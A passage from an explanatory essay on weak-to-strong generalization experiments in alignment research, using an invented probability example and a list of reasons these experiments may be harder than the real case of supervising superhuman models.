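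An invented example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on a superhuman system, and a method that wouldn't work there still passes the experiment 60% of the time. If the experiment is easier in every respect, a method that would work should nearly always pass, say 95% of the time. If the experiment is harder in some respects, the same method might pass only 70% of the time.

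| Chance that a working method passes | Chance it works, after a pass | Chance it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 70% | 33% | 24% |

In the first row, a failure nearly rules the method out, while a pass raises its chances only a little. In the second, neither result changes the original 30% estimate much.

Several differences do make the experiments harder than the real case might be:

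- **The supervisors work alone.** A small model labels each example in one pass. People can take more time, consult one another, use tools and ask AI systems for help.
- **All the labels may come from one source.** A single model repeats its own systematic errors. Different people's errors may partly cancel, unless they share the same misconception.
- **The gap can be wider.** The largest student used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that a gap equivalent to perhaps ten thousand times might be enough for the first systems that could take over alignment research.
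- **The students may be less capable than future ones.** On language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. If that continues, future systems will be easier to elicit knowledge from, although the trend in chess went the other way.
- **The answer key contains errors.** If the ceiling model has learned them and the student hasn't, the student's PGR will be too low.

A failed experiment also rules out only the method the researchers tried, with the settings they used. In chess, someone who tried ordinary finetuning but not bootstrapping would have been too pessimistic.

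The same caution applies to the low PGR in reward modelling and to the pessimism about human feedback that Burns and colleagues drew from it. The real problem could be worse if models can copy their supervisors more easily and the abilities we want are less familiar to them. But the experiment used a human labeller's choices as the answer key, so errors in the key may account for some of the shortfall. The weak supervisors also had none of the help that people would have. The result is a good reason not to rely on ordinary finetuning alone, but it is much weaker evidence about what people could achieve if they could question the model and check its answers, as Bowman's participants did.
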